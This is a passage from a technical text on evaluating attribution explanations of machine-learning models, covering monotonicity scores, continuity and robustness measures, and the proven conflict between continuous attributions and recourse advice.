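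AIX360's tutorial applies the test to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, that identifies the species of an iris from four measurements. With a baseline of zero, the LIME explanations for 25 of the 30 test flowers (83%) pass, and the tutorial concludes that the explanations are "fairly good". It does not test random rankings, so the pass rate could be due more to the forest than to LIME. The baseline is also doubtful, because setosa has the smallest petals of the three species and the forest probably classifies a flower with petals of size zero as a setosa. For a real setosa, the predicted probability of setosa may already be near its maximum before the test adds any measurements.

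trustML, another software library, averages the same pass-or-fail results and reports them as a score for a classifier together with LIME. That description is apt, because a low average can come from either one.

### Graded versions

A single fall fails an explanation however small it is, and a pass gives no credit for getting the sizes of the effects in order. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, replace the pass or fail with a fraction. Their library, XAI-Bench, adds the features from most to least important and asks how the size of each change in the output compares with the next. If Sᵢ is the set of the i top-ranked features, the change from adding the next one is

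δᵢ = E[f(x′) | Sᵢ₊₁ known] − E[f(x′) | Sᵢ known]

and the score for d features is

1/(d − 1) × Σ 1[|δᵢ| ≤ |δᵢ₊₁|], for i from 0 to d − 2

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The library averages the model's output over the values the unknown features could have, given the known ones, rather than setting the unknown features to fixed baseline values. This averaging is hard with real data, which may contain few similar cases, so Liu and colleagues use synthetic datasets whose distributions they know exactly. They also provide an option that treats the known and unknown features as independent.

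The inequality in the printed formula is reversed. Liu and colleagues describe the score in words as the fraction of features with a greater effect than the next feature in the ranking, so a good ranking should score high. Suppose the contributions are 3, 2 and 1, and unknown features contribute zero on average. The correct ranking then produces changes of 3, 2 and 1, which score 1 by the description but 0 by the formula, while the reverse ranking scores 1 by the formula. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) corrects the inequality to match the description. However, it estimates each feature's effect by removing that feature alone, so its version is not cumulative like the original.

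Liu and colleagues recommend the measure because it is cumulative, which they think makes it better suited to correlated features than measures that remove one feature at a time. But they warn that it tests each feature against only one set of others, which can be unreliable for highly nonlinear models.

The risk score from the previous section, with 4 points for either or both missed payments and 1 for a house move, shows the problem. If missing features are set to zero, the Shapley values (2, 2, 1) produce changes of 4, 0 and 1. In the direction that the words describe, one of the two comparisons succeeds, so the score is ½. The attribution (0, 0, 1), which gives the payments no credit, produces changes of 1, 4 and 0 and also scores ½. This tie is an improvement on the rank correlation, under which (0, 0, 1) scored higher than the Shapley values. But rankings such as that of (4, 0, 1) get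 a perfect score, even though (4, 0, 1) gives one missed payment all the credit and the other none when their roles are identical.

In *BEExAI*, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) adapt the graded measure for a library that compares explanations of models for tabular data. They use a baseline of zero in their published comparisons. For classifiers, they keep the signs of the attributions, since a feature can count for or against the predicted class. For regression models, they rank features by the absolute value of their attributions, because a rise or a fall in the output can show that a feature matters.

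The BEExAI library's code handles the inequality differently. It adds the most important features first, although its own description refers to the least important, and tracks the remaining distance to the full prediction. For contributions (3, 2, 1), the distances should be 6, 3, 1 and 0. The changes are then −3, −2 and −1, which increase, so the correct order satisfies the same inequality without absolute values. But the code puts the baseline output, here 0, first in the list instead of the distance of 6. The list becomes 0, 3, 1, 0, its changes are 3, −2 and −1, and the correct ranking scores only ½. Adding the contributions in the order 1, 3, 2 gives the same score.

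BEExAI averages the distances over all inputs in a batch before it compares the steps, so the score describes one average curve. The averaging can hide mistakes in some explanations.

Small differences between these scores also mean little when a table has few columns. Sithakoul and colleagues tested a neural network that predicts a quantity from the nine features of the Diamonds dataset, and averaged the results over five runs. Each run made eight comparisons, for a total of 40. The gradient scored 0.875 and a sampled version of Shapley values scored 0.825, a difference of only two successful comparisons (35 against 33). On faithfulness correlation, which works much like sensitivity-n on random groups of features, Shapley values scored far higher than the gradient, at 0.884 against 0.302. Across all the datasets, Shapley values came first for neural networks at least 59% of the time on four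 other faithfulness measures, but only 33% of the time on monotonicity.

Including random attributions in the comparison makes such scores easier to interpret. BEExAI's code can score a random ranking alongside the real one. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) uses XAI-Bench to assess a new kind of model and also includes importances drawn at random from a normal distribution.

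### One name in one library

The library Quantus contains both the incremental test and the variance-based version of the rank correlation, so a paper that reports only "monotonicity, computed with Quantus" does not identify which measure it used. The metric list in Quantus' ImageNet tutorial calls the incremental test "Monotonicity-Arya", and the library's page on the Python Package Index describes it as starting from a reference baseline. Sithakoul and colleagues note that several of the library's 37 metrics overlap or are versions of one another. More broadly, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that papers on explanations often use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same one.

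### Monotonic methods and monotonic models

In game theory, monotonicity is an axiom that Young proposed in 1985 for methods of dividing credit. It concerns the same feature in two situations. If adding the feature changes the output by at least as much in the first situation as in the second, whichever features are already present, then its score must be at least as high in the first. Young proved that only Shapley values satisfy this axiom together with completeness and equal scores for features with identical roles.

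Integrated gradients violates the axiom in the loan example. Suppose an applicant's collateral supports a loan of 3 and her income rises from 2 to 4, so the loan rises from 2 to 3. With the collateral present, including her income now raises the loan by 3 instead of 2. Without collateral, income still adds nothing. Its integrated-gradients score nevertheless falls from 2 to 0, because the collateral is now the smaller figure, while its Shapley value rises from 1 to 1.5. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) studies related axioms for models in which raising a feature never lowers the output. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give such a feature a score of at least zero when the input is no lower than the baseline, but integrated gradients fails a stricter axiom that applies to each change in the feature.

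Models with that property are also called monotonic. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) describes monotonicity of the classifier as the most important assumption for computing explanations based on formal logic. In *MonoNet*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2019) built a neural network that is monotonic with respect to one of its hidden layers, a year before their paper on the rank correlation. They make the weights above that layer positive by passing them through the exponential function, so that raising one unit cannot raise an output in some contexts and lower it in others. A further rescaling lets each unit either consistently raise or consistently lower each output. This makes the model easier to understand but does not measure the quality of an explanation. If raising any input never lowers the predicted class's probability, and no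 baseline value exceeds the actual input value, every attribution passes the incremental test.

| Name | Inputs | Output range | What passes or scores best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | Absolute attributions; expected error of each feature | −1 to 1 | The two rankings match |
| Incremental test | Attributions; baseline; class probabilities | True or false | The probability never falls as features are added, least important first |
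| XAI-Bench, as described in words | Ranking; average outputs with some features unknown | 0 to 1 | Each added feature changes the output more than the next, most important first |
| XAI-Bench, as printed | The same | 0 to 1 | Each added feature changes the output no more than the next |
| BEExAI | Ranking; baseline; outputs averaged over a batch | 0 to 1 | The distance to the full prediction shrinks by smaller and smaller steps, apart from the irregular first entry |
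| Young's axiom | An attribution method | Holds or fails | A feature's score never falls when all its effects stay the same or grow |
| Monotonic (increasing) model | A model | Holds or fails | Raising an input never lowers the output |

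## Continuity and the ways of measuring it

Continuity concerns how much an explanation changes when the input barely changes, whereas monotonicity is assessed on one input at a time. Suppose a lender refuses two applicants whose details match except that one earns a dollar more, and the explanations attribute one refusal to debt and the other to age. Either explanation might look reasonable alone, but it is hard to believe both. Montavon and colleagues therefore ask that nearly equivalent inputs get nearly equivalent explanations, assuming the model's output is continuous, meaning it never jumps. Dembinsky and colleagues list continuity among seven qualities a good explanation should have.

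Montavon and colleagues measure it by the largest change in the map relative to the change in the input:

max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂, over all pairs x ≠ x′

Here e(x) is the attribution map for the input x. The L1 norm in the numerator adds up the absolute changes in all the scores, and the L2 norm in the denominator is the straight-line distance between the two inputs. Lower values are better. The value tends to grow with image size because the L1 norm sums over pixels. If all 50,176 scores in a 224 by 224 pixel map change by the same amount, the L1 norm of that change is 224 times its L2 norm.

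In one demonstration, Montavon and colleagues slid a handwritten "2" from left to right and added up the scores in each quarter of the image. The network's output varied relatively little, but the scores varied strongly for both the gradient and simple Taylor decomposition, which amounts to input times gradient in networks without bias terms. Of the methods they compared, only deep Taylor LRP, which Montavon had helped to develop, gave reasonably continuous scores. Deep Taylor LRP passes the output back through the network layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it.

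### Why the maximum can be infinite

Suppose a model calculates income tax, charging nothing on the first $10,000 and 20% on the rest. With income x in thousands of dollars, the tax is

f(x) = 0.2 × max(0, x − 10)

This is a network with a single rectified linear unit (ReLU). Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* that the derivative of a ReLU is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative. The gradient of the tax therefore jumps from 0 to 0.2 at an income of 10, although the tax itself rises without a jump.

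For incomes of 9.9 and 10.1, the gradient changes by 0.2 and the income by 0.2, so the ratio is 1. For incomes of 9.999 and 10.001, the gradient still changes by 0.2 but the income by only 0.002, so the ratio is 100. The ratio grows without limit as the two incomes approach 10 from opposite sides. With one feature and a baseline of zero, the integrated gradients score is the tax itself, so its ratio never exceeds 0.2.

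A trained network has many such units, so thresholds like this one occur throughout its input space. Montavon and colleagues also draw the jumps for a small network that returns the larger of two inputs.

Software can only try a finite number of pairs, so it returns a finite value even when the true maximum is infinite. If every sampled pair lies above the threshold, the gradient's ratio is 0, a perfect score. If one pair is a dollar apart and straddles the threshold, the ratio is 200. The model and the explanation method are the same in both cases, so the score mostly reflects how close the sampled pairs happened to be. Even when the true maximum is finite, the sampled value can fall below it, because the sample may miss the worst pair, but cannot exceed it.

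### The fragility demonstrations and what followed

Much of the interest in continuity came from attacks on attribution maps. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) credit several papers with introducing these attacks, including Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) and Dombrowski and colleagues (2019). The attacker starts with an image and its predicted class, then searches for a very similar image that gets the same class but a very different map. A map that appears to show that a model ignores, say, a patient's skin colour might therefore be the result of a few invisible changes to the pixels.

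Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched for a small change to a photograph of a dog that would alter its gradient map as much as possible. The original and altered photographs looked almost identical to the human eye, and the network classified both as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their maps were strikingly different. Changing a map considerably does not always require a deliberate search. When they added random noise to handwritten digits, the predicted probability barely moved, but the maps changed considerably, most of all for LIME and for occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes.

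There are two arguments for continuity. The first is that an explanation that is valid around an input should stay roughly constant near it. The second, more practical argument is that a stable explanation can stand in for the model when someone wants to predict its behavior in similar cases. For example, an applicant who learns that debt decided her case will probably act on that next month, when her figures have changed a little.

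Some later research added a penalty for unstable attributions to network training. Other work studied explanations that are smooth by construction. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how quickly attributions can change for SmoothGrad, the noise-averaged gradient, and for C-LIME, a version of LIME. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model's gradient is never larger than G, the attributions can change by at most G/(2σ) per unit of change in the input, regardless of the number of features.

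In the tax example, noise with a standard deviation of $500 limits the smoothed gradient's rate of change to 0.2/(2 × 0.5) = 0.2 per $1,000 of income. The actual maximum is about 0.16, whereas the plain gradient's rate of change has no maximum. But SmoothGrad is more continuous because it describes the neighbourhood of an input rather than the input itself. It gives an income of $9,900 a score of 0.084, although someone earning that amount pays no tax and would pay none on the next dollar. With noise of $5,000, the map is smoother still, and even an income of $5,000 gets a score of 0.032.

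The theorem also assumes an exact average. A program that averages the tax gradient over 50 fixed noise values replaces the jump of 0.2 with up to 50 jumps of 0.004. The true maximum ratio is still infinite, but a test is less likely to detect it.

### Scoring the neighbourhood of one input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola see no reason to expect similar explanations for very distant inputs, so they look only near the input being explained. Their local Lipschitz estimate is

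max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

They set ε to 0.1 and, for convenience, let each feature vary by up to that amount instead of limiting the total distance. To find the worst neighbour, they used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial based on the earlier ones, with up to 200 trials per input. LIME and SHAP are slow, so they were given only 40 trials, which probably made them look more stable than they are. Even so, both were less stable overall than gradient-based methods.

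Part of that instability may come from random sampling rather than from changes in the input. LIME and many versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so two runs on the same input give slightly different scores. If the scores differ by about 0.01, a neighbour at a distance of 0.0001 will produce a ratio of about 100, even if the change in the input had no effect. The tests on standard tabular datasets also used random forests, whose output changes in steps, so these models break the assumption that Montavon and colleagues made.

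For categorical data, where a change of 0.1 makes no sense, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take neighbours from the test set instead. On COMPAS, they compared defendants with similar ones among about 600 others. This avoids unrealistic inputs, but it provides little information about a person who has no close neighbours in the data.

Restricting the search to a neighbourhood does not remove the infinite ratios. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, point this out for the gradients of ReLU networks and propose maximum sensitivity, which drops the division:

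max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

Maximum sensitivity is finite whenever the scores are bounded, and random sampling estimates it more reliably than it estimates the ratio. In the tax example with r = 0.5, the gradient at an income of 9.9 has a maximum sensitivity of 0.2. Any sampled income above 10 is enough to find this value, whereas the ratio keeps growing as samples approach the threshold. Average sensitivity uses the mean over the neighbours instead of the maximum, so a single neighbour with very different scores affects it less.

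The drawback is that the score depends strongly on the radius. With r = 0.5, an income of 9.6 scores 0.2, but an income of 9.4 scores 0 because the threshold is just outside the radius. Kiourti and colleagues describe a version from Bhatt and colleagues that also requires neighbours to have the same predicted class and lets every feature vary by up to a fixed amount.

None of these measures corrects for the scale of the attributions. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call their ratio unitless and use it to compare methods, but multiplying every attribution by ten makes the ratio ten times larger. Scale alone can therefore determine which method scores as more stable. At the tax threshold, for example, the gradient jumps by 0.2 and input times gradient jumps by 2, because the income there is 10. Maximum sensitivity makes the gradient look about ten times as stable, although both methods jump at the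 same place for the same reason.

Relative input stability, from Agarwal and colleagues (2022), deals with scale by using proportional changes. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, give the formula as

max ‖(e(x′) − e(x)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min)

The divisions by e(x) and x apply to each feature separately, and ε_min is a small number that keeps the denominator away from zero. For classifiers, the original definition counts only neighbours with the same predicted class. Multiplying all the scores by ten no longer changes the result, but small changes in scores near zero can inflate it. Suppose a map is (2, 0.01) and both inputs change by 1%. If the second score rises from 0.01 to 0.03, the result is about 141. If the first rises from 2 to 2.2, the result is only about 7, although the first feature is the one that matters.

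Schiller and colleagues applied the measure to attributions of a model's uncertainty, which show how much each feature contributes to the uncertainty of a prediction. They therefore required neighbours to have similar uncertainty. On wine data with 11 features, using one method of estimating uncertainty, SHAP had the best (lowest) average, 4.5, compared with 24 to 26 for integrated gradients, input times gradient and a version of LRP, and 510 for LIME. But when they reran SHAP on the same wines with different random seeds, its feature rankings had an average correlation of only 0.005 with the earlier ones.

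SHAP's maps were probably too flat for this to matter. Their average entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread, was 2.378, close to the 2.398 that 11 equal scores would give. In such a map, tiny random differences can change the order of the scores while their values stay nearly constant. Flatness cannot fully explain the result, since LIME's maps were almost as even. But Schiller and colleagues found that a few extreme cases dominated the averages, and they advise against using the mean for this measure.

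For heatmaps, researchers can borrow a measure of how alike two pictures look. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two maps:

(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the scores in the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of those scores, σ₁₂ is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. The final score is the average over the windows and equals 1 for identical maps.

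In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) used SSIM to compare an image's map with that of a noisy copy. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 on normalised images, which is little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary picture. They rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, so multiplying every score by the same factor does not affect the result. The comparison would therefore miss a halving of every score, which a reader might care about.

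Even this faint noise changed the maps a great deal. Grad-CAM builds a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network. Its maps had an average similarity of 0.38 for a standard network trained on 50 categories of photographs. The similarity rose to 0.61 when Arrighi and colleagues trained the same architecture with a supervised contrastive loss, which teaches the network to represent images of the same class similarly. The explanation method was the same in both cases, so a continuity score measures a method and a model together, and we can infer little from it about either alone.

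| Measure | What counts as a neighbour | Must the prediction stay the same? | Map multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montavon and colleagues' maximum | Any other input | No | Value rises tenfold |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | An input, or a test case, within ε | No | Value rises tenfold |
| Maximum or average sensitivity | An input within r | Not in the basic form; Bhatt and colleagues require the same class | Value rises tenfold |
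| Relative input stability | A slightly altered copy | Yes, the same class | No effect |
| SSIM on rescaled maps | A copy with random noise | No | No effect |

### Similar inputs with similar outputs

In a December 2025 paper, Kiourti and colleagues object to most of these choices of neighbour, arguing that a model may process two inputs differently even if they look alike to a person or are numerically close. For one small photograph, random changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value made the network misclassify about half of the altered copies. With a limit of 0.06, it misclassified 85%. A test that includes such copies compares explanations of different predictions, so it measures a weakness of the network as if it were a fault of the explanation method.

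They therefore define similar inputs by two conditions:

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ρ

F is the logit of the predicted class, the network's raw score before it is converted into a probability. The measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖₂ over such inputs, so lower values are better. A generative adversarial network finds the inputs. In it, one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Training uses about 1,500 copies of the original image, with further penalties on the first network meant to keep the class the same and control the logit. It takes 46 seconds for a small colour image and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

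For each dataset, Kiourti and colleagues compared a well-trained network with one stopped after an epoch or two. Their accuracies were 99.1% and about 69% on handwritten digits, 83.9% and 56.9% on small photographs, and 94.5% and 76.5% on chest X-rays. Sensitivity ranked the explanation methods differently for the two networks. On the photographs, integrated gradients came last for the well-trained network and fourth for the less-trained one, and on the X-rays guided backpropagation fell from third to last. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset.

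They take this consistency as evidence that OSR measures the method and not the network, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Attributions depend on the model, so a method could be more stable on one network than on another, and a good measure would then change its ranking. OSR also depends on the scale of the map. If one method's attribution scores are always much larger than another's, that alone could keep their order the same on every network. Scale cannot explain everything, because sensitivity also depends on scale and its rankings did change.

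The output condition is also looser than it sounds, because δ is 5 in the examples Kiourti and colleagues show. If the logit of the predicted class drops by 5 and the others stay the same, a probability of 0.99 falls to 0.40. They chose a high δ to include as many similar images as possible, and they rely on the predicted class staying the same to limit the drop. In practice, this makes the test close to the same-class condition that Bhatt and colleagues used. The test also sets no explicit ρ, since training on copies of one image is supposed to keep the results close to that image.

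Checking the output is still a good idea, and it does not require a generative network. A tester could add noise in the usual way and discard every copy whose probability changes by more than, say, 0.01. The bull mastiff and its altered copy would easily pass this check, so the difference between their maps would still count against the gradient.

### Maps that never change

A more basic weakness of all the measures so far is that they give a perfect score to an explanation method that ignores the input and always returns the same map, such as a bright patch in the middle of the picture. The map never changes between inputs, so the method gets 0 on every ratio and difference and 1 on SSIM, even though the map contains no information about the model. Yeh and colleagues warn that reducing sensitivity may push an explanation towards this "vacuous constant explanation". A method that returns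 the input as its own attribution also does well, with a local Lipschitz estimate of exactly 1 for any model.

In Kiourti and colleagues' experiments, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, which they measured by removing groups of pixels, much like sensitivity-n. Integrated gradients and input times gradient were less robust but had higher fidelity. This is expected if smoothing removes some information about the model's behavior from the attributions, although removing pixels also has problems as a test.

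Huang, Mezzi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Veil of Similarity*, propose a measure that does not reward constant maps. They call it semantic continuity, because it relies on changes that mean something to a person, such as gradually adding glasses to a face. The explanation should move further from its starting point as the change grows. Since a model may not notice the change, they refine this to follow the model's confidence P in the new class:

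if P(xₛ) > P(xₜ), then D(e(xₛ), e(x₀)) > D(e(xₜ), e(x₀))

Here x₀ is the original image, xₛ and xₜ are altered versions of it, and D is a distance between maps. The score is the correlation between the changes in confidence and the distances between maps. Multiplying the map by ten does not affect the score.

The first experiments used a network that told triangles from circles perfectly, so the maps could be compared directly with the size of the change in the image. As a triangle rotated through 30 degrees, Grad-CAM's maps moved away from the first one almost steadily, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.967. LIME's map did not change at all, so it had no score, whereas a sensitivity measure would have given it a perfect one. When a circle gradually became a triangle, Grad-CAM's correlation fell to 0.586, while RISE, which covers random parts of the image and averages the results,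 reached 0.947.

For a harder test, Huang and colleagues trained a network to detect glasses and used generative models to add glasses to each of 48 faces in 20 steps. They discuss only four of these series in detail, so the comparison between methods rests on very few cases. The result also depends on the measure of distance between maps. In a series where the network correctly detected the glasses, RISE beat Grad-CAM by 0.863 to 0.795 with mean squared difference, but lost by 0.768 to 0.795 with Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the scores would have to move to turn one map into the other. Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the choice of perturbation and distance could bias a continuity test towards a desired result.

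Semantic continuity can also penalize a map that correctly stays the same. Between incomes of $11,000 and $20,000, the tax rises steadily and the gradient is correctly 0.2 throughout. Because the gradient is constant, its correlation with the tax is undefined and it gets no score, like LIME's unchanging map of the triangle.

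## When an abrupt change in the explanation is correct

Continuity measures count every abrupt change in an attribution map as a fault, but sometimes the change describes the model accurately. Montavon and colleagues illustrate discontinuity with a function that returns the larger of two inputs, neither of them negative:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂)

Suppose a university counts only the better of a student's two exam marks. With marks measured in hundreds of points, one student has 1.01 and 1.00, and another has 1.00 and 1.01. Both get a result of 1.01, but the gradient is (1, 0) for the first student and (0, 1) for the second. The attribution scores change by 2 in total and the inputs are 0.0141 apart, so the ratio is about 141. With marks of 1.001 and 1.000, it would be about 1,414, and it grows without limit as the two marks approach each other.

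The two outputs are identical, so even a test like Kiourti and colleagues', which compares only inputs with similar outputs, would penalize the gradient for this jump.

### Small changes and shares of the total

Deep Taylor LRP, the layer-by-layer method that Montavon and colleagues favour, gives a continuous map for the same function. They build the function as a network with three hidden units:

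h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

f = max(0, ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ½h₃)

When x₁ is larger, h₂ is zero, and the output x₁ is the sum of ½(x₁ − x₂) from h₁ and ½(x₁ + x₂) from h₃. Their rule for non-negative inputs passes each unit's share back to the inputs that have a positive weight in it, in proportion to input times weight. Only x₁ has a positive weight in h₁, so x₁ gets that whole share. The share from h₃ splits into ½x₁ and ½x₂. The totals are

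(x₁ − ½x₂, ½x₂)

Shapley values with a zero baseline give the same map. If x₁ comes first, it adds x₁ and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ comes first, it adds x₂ and x₁ adds x₁ − x₂. Averaging the two orders gives attributions of x₁ − ½x₂ for x₁ and ½x₂ for x₂.

| Map | Marks 1.01 and 1.00 | Marks 1.00 and 1.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 141 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) | 143 |
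| Deep Taylor LRP; Shapley values, zero baseline | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) | 1.4 |

The two maps differ because the gradient describes the effect of a small change, while the Shapley values describe how the result builds up from zero. If re-marking adds half a point to the first student's better exam, her result rises by half a point, but half a point on the other exam changes nothing. For the second student, the other exam is the better one, so the effects are reversed. A correct map of these effects has to jump, because one that changed gradually would be wrong about at least one of the students. The Shapley values reasonably give the two marks almost equal credit, since either mark alone would have produced a result of at least 1.00.

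The gradient is correct here, but only for very small changes. If re-marking added two points to the first student's weaker exam, her result would rise by one point, although the gradient gives that exam zero. The closer the two marks are, the smaller the range of changes for which the gradient is correct. The jump is correct, but it is still a good reason not to rely on the gradient for larger changes.

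A map can also be continuous without being sensible. Because the marks are never negative, the same function can be written as max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂). If we build the network this way, the deep Taylor rule gives the first student (0.01, 1.00) and the second (0, 1.01). The ratio is still 1.4, but nearly all the credit for the first student's result now goes to her weaker exam.

### Jumps in a trained network

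A trained network can also switch abruptly from one basis for a prediction to another. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, point out that an unchanged predicted class is a weak guarantee of unchanged reasoning. With two classes, even random reasoning would give the same answer half the time.

To demonstrate this without relying on an attribution method, they trained a two-stage classifier for the sentiment of film reviews. The first stage selects about 20% of the words, and the second stage sees only those words. They then replaced about 10% of the words in each sentence with words of similar meaning, searching for replacements that would change the selection as much as possible without changing the predicted class. For 31.8% of the sentences, they found a version whose selection shared no words with the original selection, even when they counted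 synonyms as the same word. This rose to 50.5% when they replaced 20% of the words.

An attribution that stayed the same for such a pair of sentences would be wrong about at least one of them. However, this classifier either keeps or discards each word, so a slight change in the first stage can make it keep a different word. An ordinary network uses every word to some extent and may change less abruptly. The experiment shows that a jump can come from the model, but it does not show how often the model causes the jumps seen in published attacks on attribution maps. Ju and colleagues suggest testing attribution methods on models that resist such attacks and leaving out low-confidence predictions.

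### Attributions as advice

Continuity can also conflict with giving people useful advice. A rejected applicant may want to know what she could change to get a different decision. Researchers call this option recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some models no attribution method can be continuous and also point everyone who has recourse towards it.

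Their main example is an automatic check on profile pictures, inspired by van Erven's frustrating attempts to get a new Dutch railway card. Let x be the average brightness of the person minus that of the background, scaled so that the check accepts a picture when f(x) = x² is at least 1. A picture can therefore pass with a light person on a dark background (x ≥ 1) or a dark person on a light one (x ≤ −1). Suppose a user's reach, the most she can change x, is 1.2.

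An attribution φ is recourse sensitive if, for every input x from which success is possible,

φ(x) = α(y − x), for some α > 0 and some y that is successful and within reach

Success can mean crossing a threshold, as it does here, or raising the output by a given amount or percentage. The definition also allows for limits on what a person can change; for example, age can only increase.

This requirement is weak because the attribution only has to point towards one successful option, and its length does not matter. If the user cannot succeed, the attribution can be anything. If she has already succeeded, it can be zero, because y can then equal x. It cannot be zero if she still needs to change something and can.

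The proof for the picture check takes four steps:

1. A user at x = −0.5 can reach −1, which is 0.5 away, but not 1, which is 1.5 away. She has to move left, so φ(−0.5) is negative.
2. A user at x = 0.5 has to move right for the same reason, so φ(0.5) is positive.
3. If φ is continuous, it cannot go from negative to positive without passing through zero, so φ(c) = 0 for some c between −0.5 and 0.5.
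4. The picture at c fails the check, since c² is less than 0.25, but an acceptable picture is at most 1 away and therefore within reach. Recourse sensitivity does not allow φ(c) to be zero.

No attribution for this model can therefore be both continuous and recourse sensitive. Theorem 3 in the paper generalizes this to any reach above zero and any measure of success that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. It requires that one output would leave a user dissatisfied and another would satisfy her, and that the possible inputs include a straight line, longer than her reach, along which she can move freely. Under these conditions, some continuous model has no attribution with both properties. The proof constructs such a model, which gives the unsatisfactory output in the middle of the line and the satisfactory one towards both ends.

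The theorem proves only that some models have this problem. The problem arises when people on one part of a line have to move left, people on another part have to move right, and those in between can do either. Fokkema and colleagues expect such cases in most non-trivial models, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with a squared feature.

### How much the conflict costs

The theorem also does not establish how many people would get bad advice. For the picture check, the gradient is 2x, which is continuous and points the right way for everyone except a user at exactly x = 0. Failing at a single point may seem acceptable in exchange for continuity.

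Requiring continuity does more harm if the attribution also has to specify how far to move. Suppose φ(x) is the recommended change, so that the user ends up at x + φ(x). As x increases from −0.5 to 0.5, this destination has to go from −1 or below to 1 or above, and if φ is continuous, it must pass through the unacceptable values in between. If φ changes by at most 4 per unit of x, the destination changes by at most 5 per unit, so it takes at least 0.4 units of x to cross the gap, and everyone in that interval would be rejected even after following the advice.

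Fokkema and colleagues also tested attribution methods on 53 versions of a simple icon of a person that differed in contrast. In one rejected picture, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave every pixel a score of zero, although darkening the background would have helped get it accepted. LIME, which used the person and the background as its two patches, gave all the pixels a large positive score. These scores don't help either, because brightening the whole picture equally leaves the contrast unchanged.

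### Ways around the theorem

One way to avoid the conflict between continuity and recourse sensitivity is to use only models for which the closest successful input is always unique. Fokkema and colleagues prove that if the successful inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set, then advising everyone to move to the closest one is both continuous and recourse sensitive. The set of acceptable pictures is in two separate pieces, so it isn't convex.

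The lender's model from the first section, which returns the smaller of two figures, satisfies this condition. An applicant who wants a loan of 2 needs both her income and her collateral to support at least 2, and the points where both do form a convex set. The advice is to raise any figure below 2 to 2. For the applicant with figures of 1 and 3, this is (1, 0), meaning she should raise the first figure by 1 and leave the second unchanged. This advice changes gradually as her figures change, although the gradient of the same model still jumps wherever the two figures are equal. But Fokkema and colleagues consider it unworkable in general to allow only such simple models, because adding one squared feature can bring the problem back.

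Fokkema and colleagues reject another option, which is to accept jumps where two successful inputs are equally close, because although few people will be at exactly such a point, many more may be near one. In the picture check, users at −0.01 and 0.01 are almost identical but would get opposite advice.

Changing the features can also help. If the explanation uses contrast rather than brightness, every user gets the same advice, "increase the contrast". But the user then has to work out whether to lighten or darken the background, which the original attribution was supposed to tell her.

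Reporting several alternatives is probably the most promising option. A user at x = 0 would learn that she can move left or right. But each alternative still disappears abruptly once it is farther than she can move. With a limit of 1.2, the explanation would include moving left to −1 at x = 0.2 but not at x = 0.21.

*Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (Leofante and Potyka, 2023) gives a limited guarantee for explanations that list several counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would get a different decision. If the explanation includes every counterfactual that is at most ε further away than the closest one, then a person's closest counterfactual also appears in the explanation for anyone less than ε/2 away who gets the same decision. With ε = 0.4, for example, a user at x = 0 whose closest counterfactuals are −1 and 1 would see both, and so would users less than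 0.2 away who get the same decision. The guarantee does not cover counterfactuals that are almost ε further away than the closest one.

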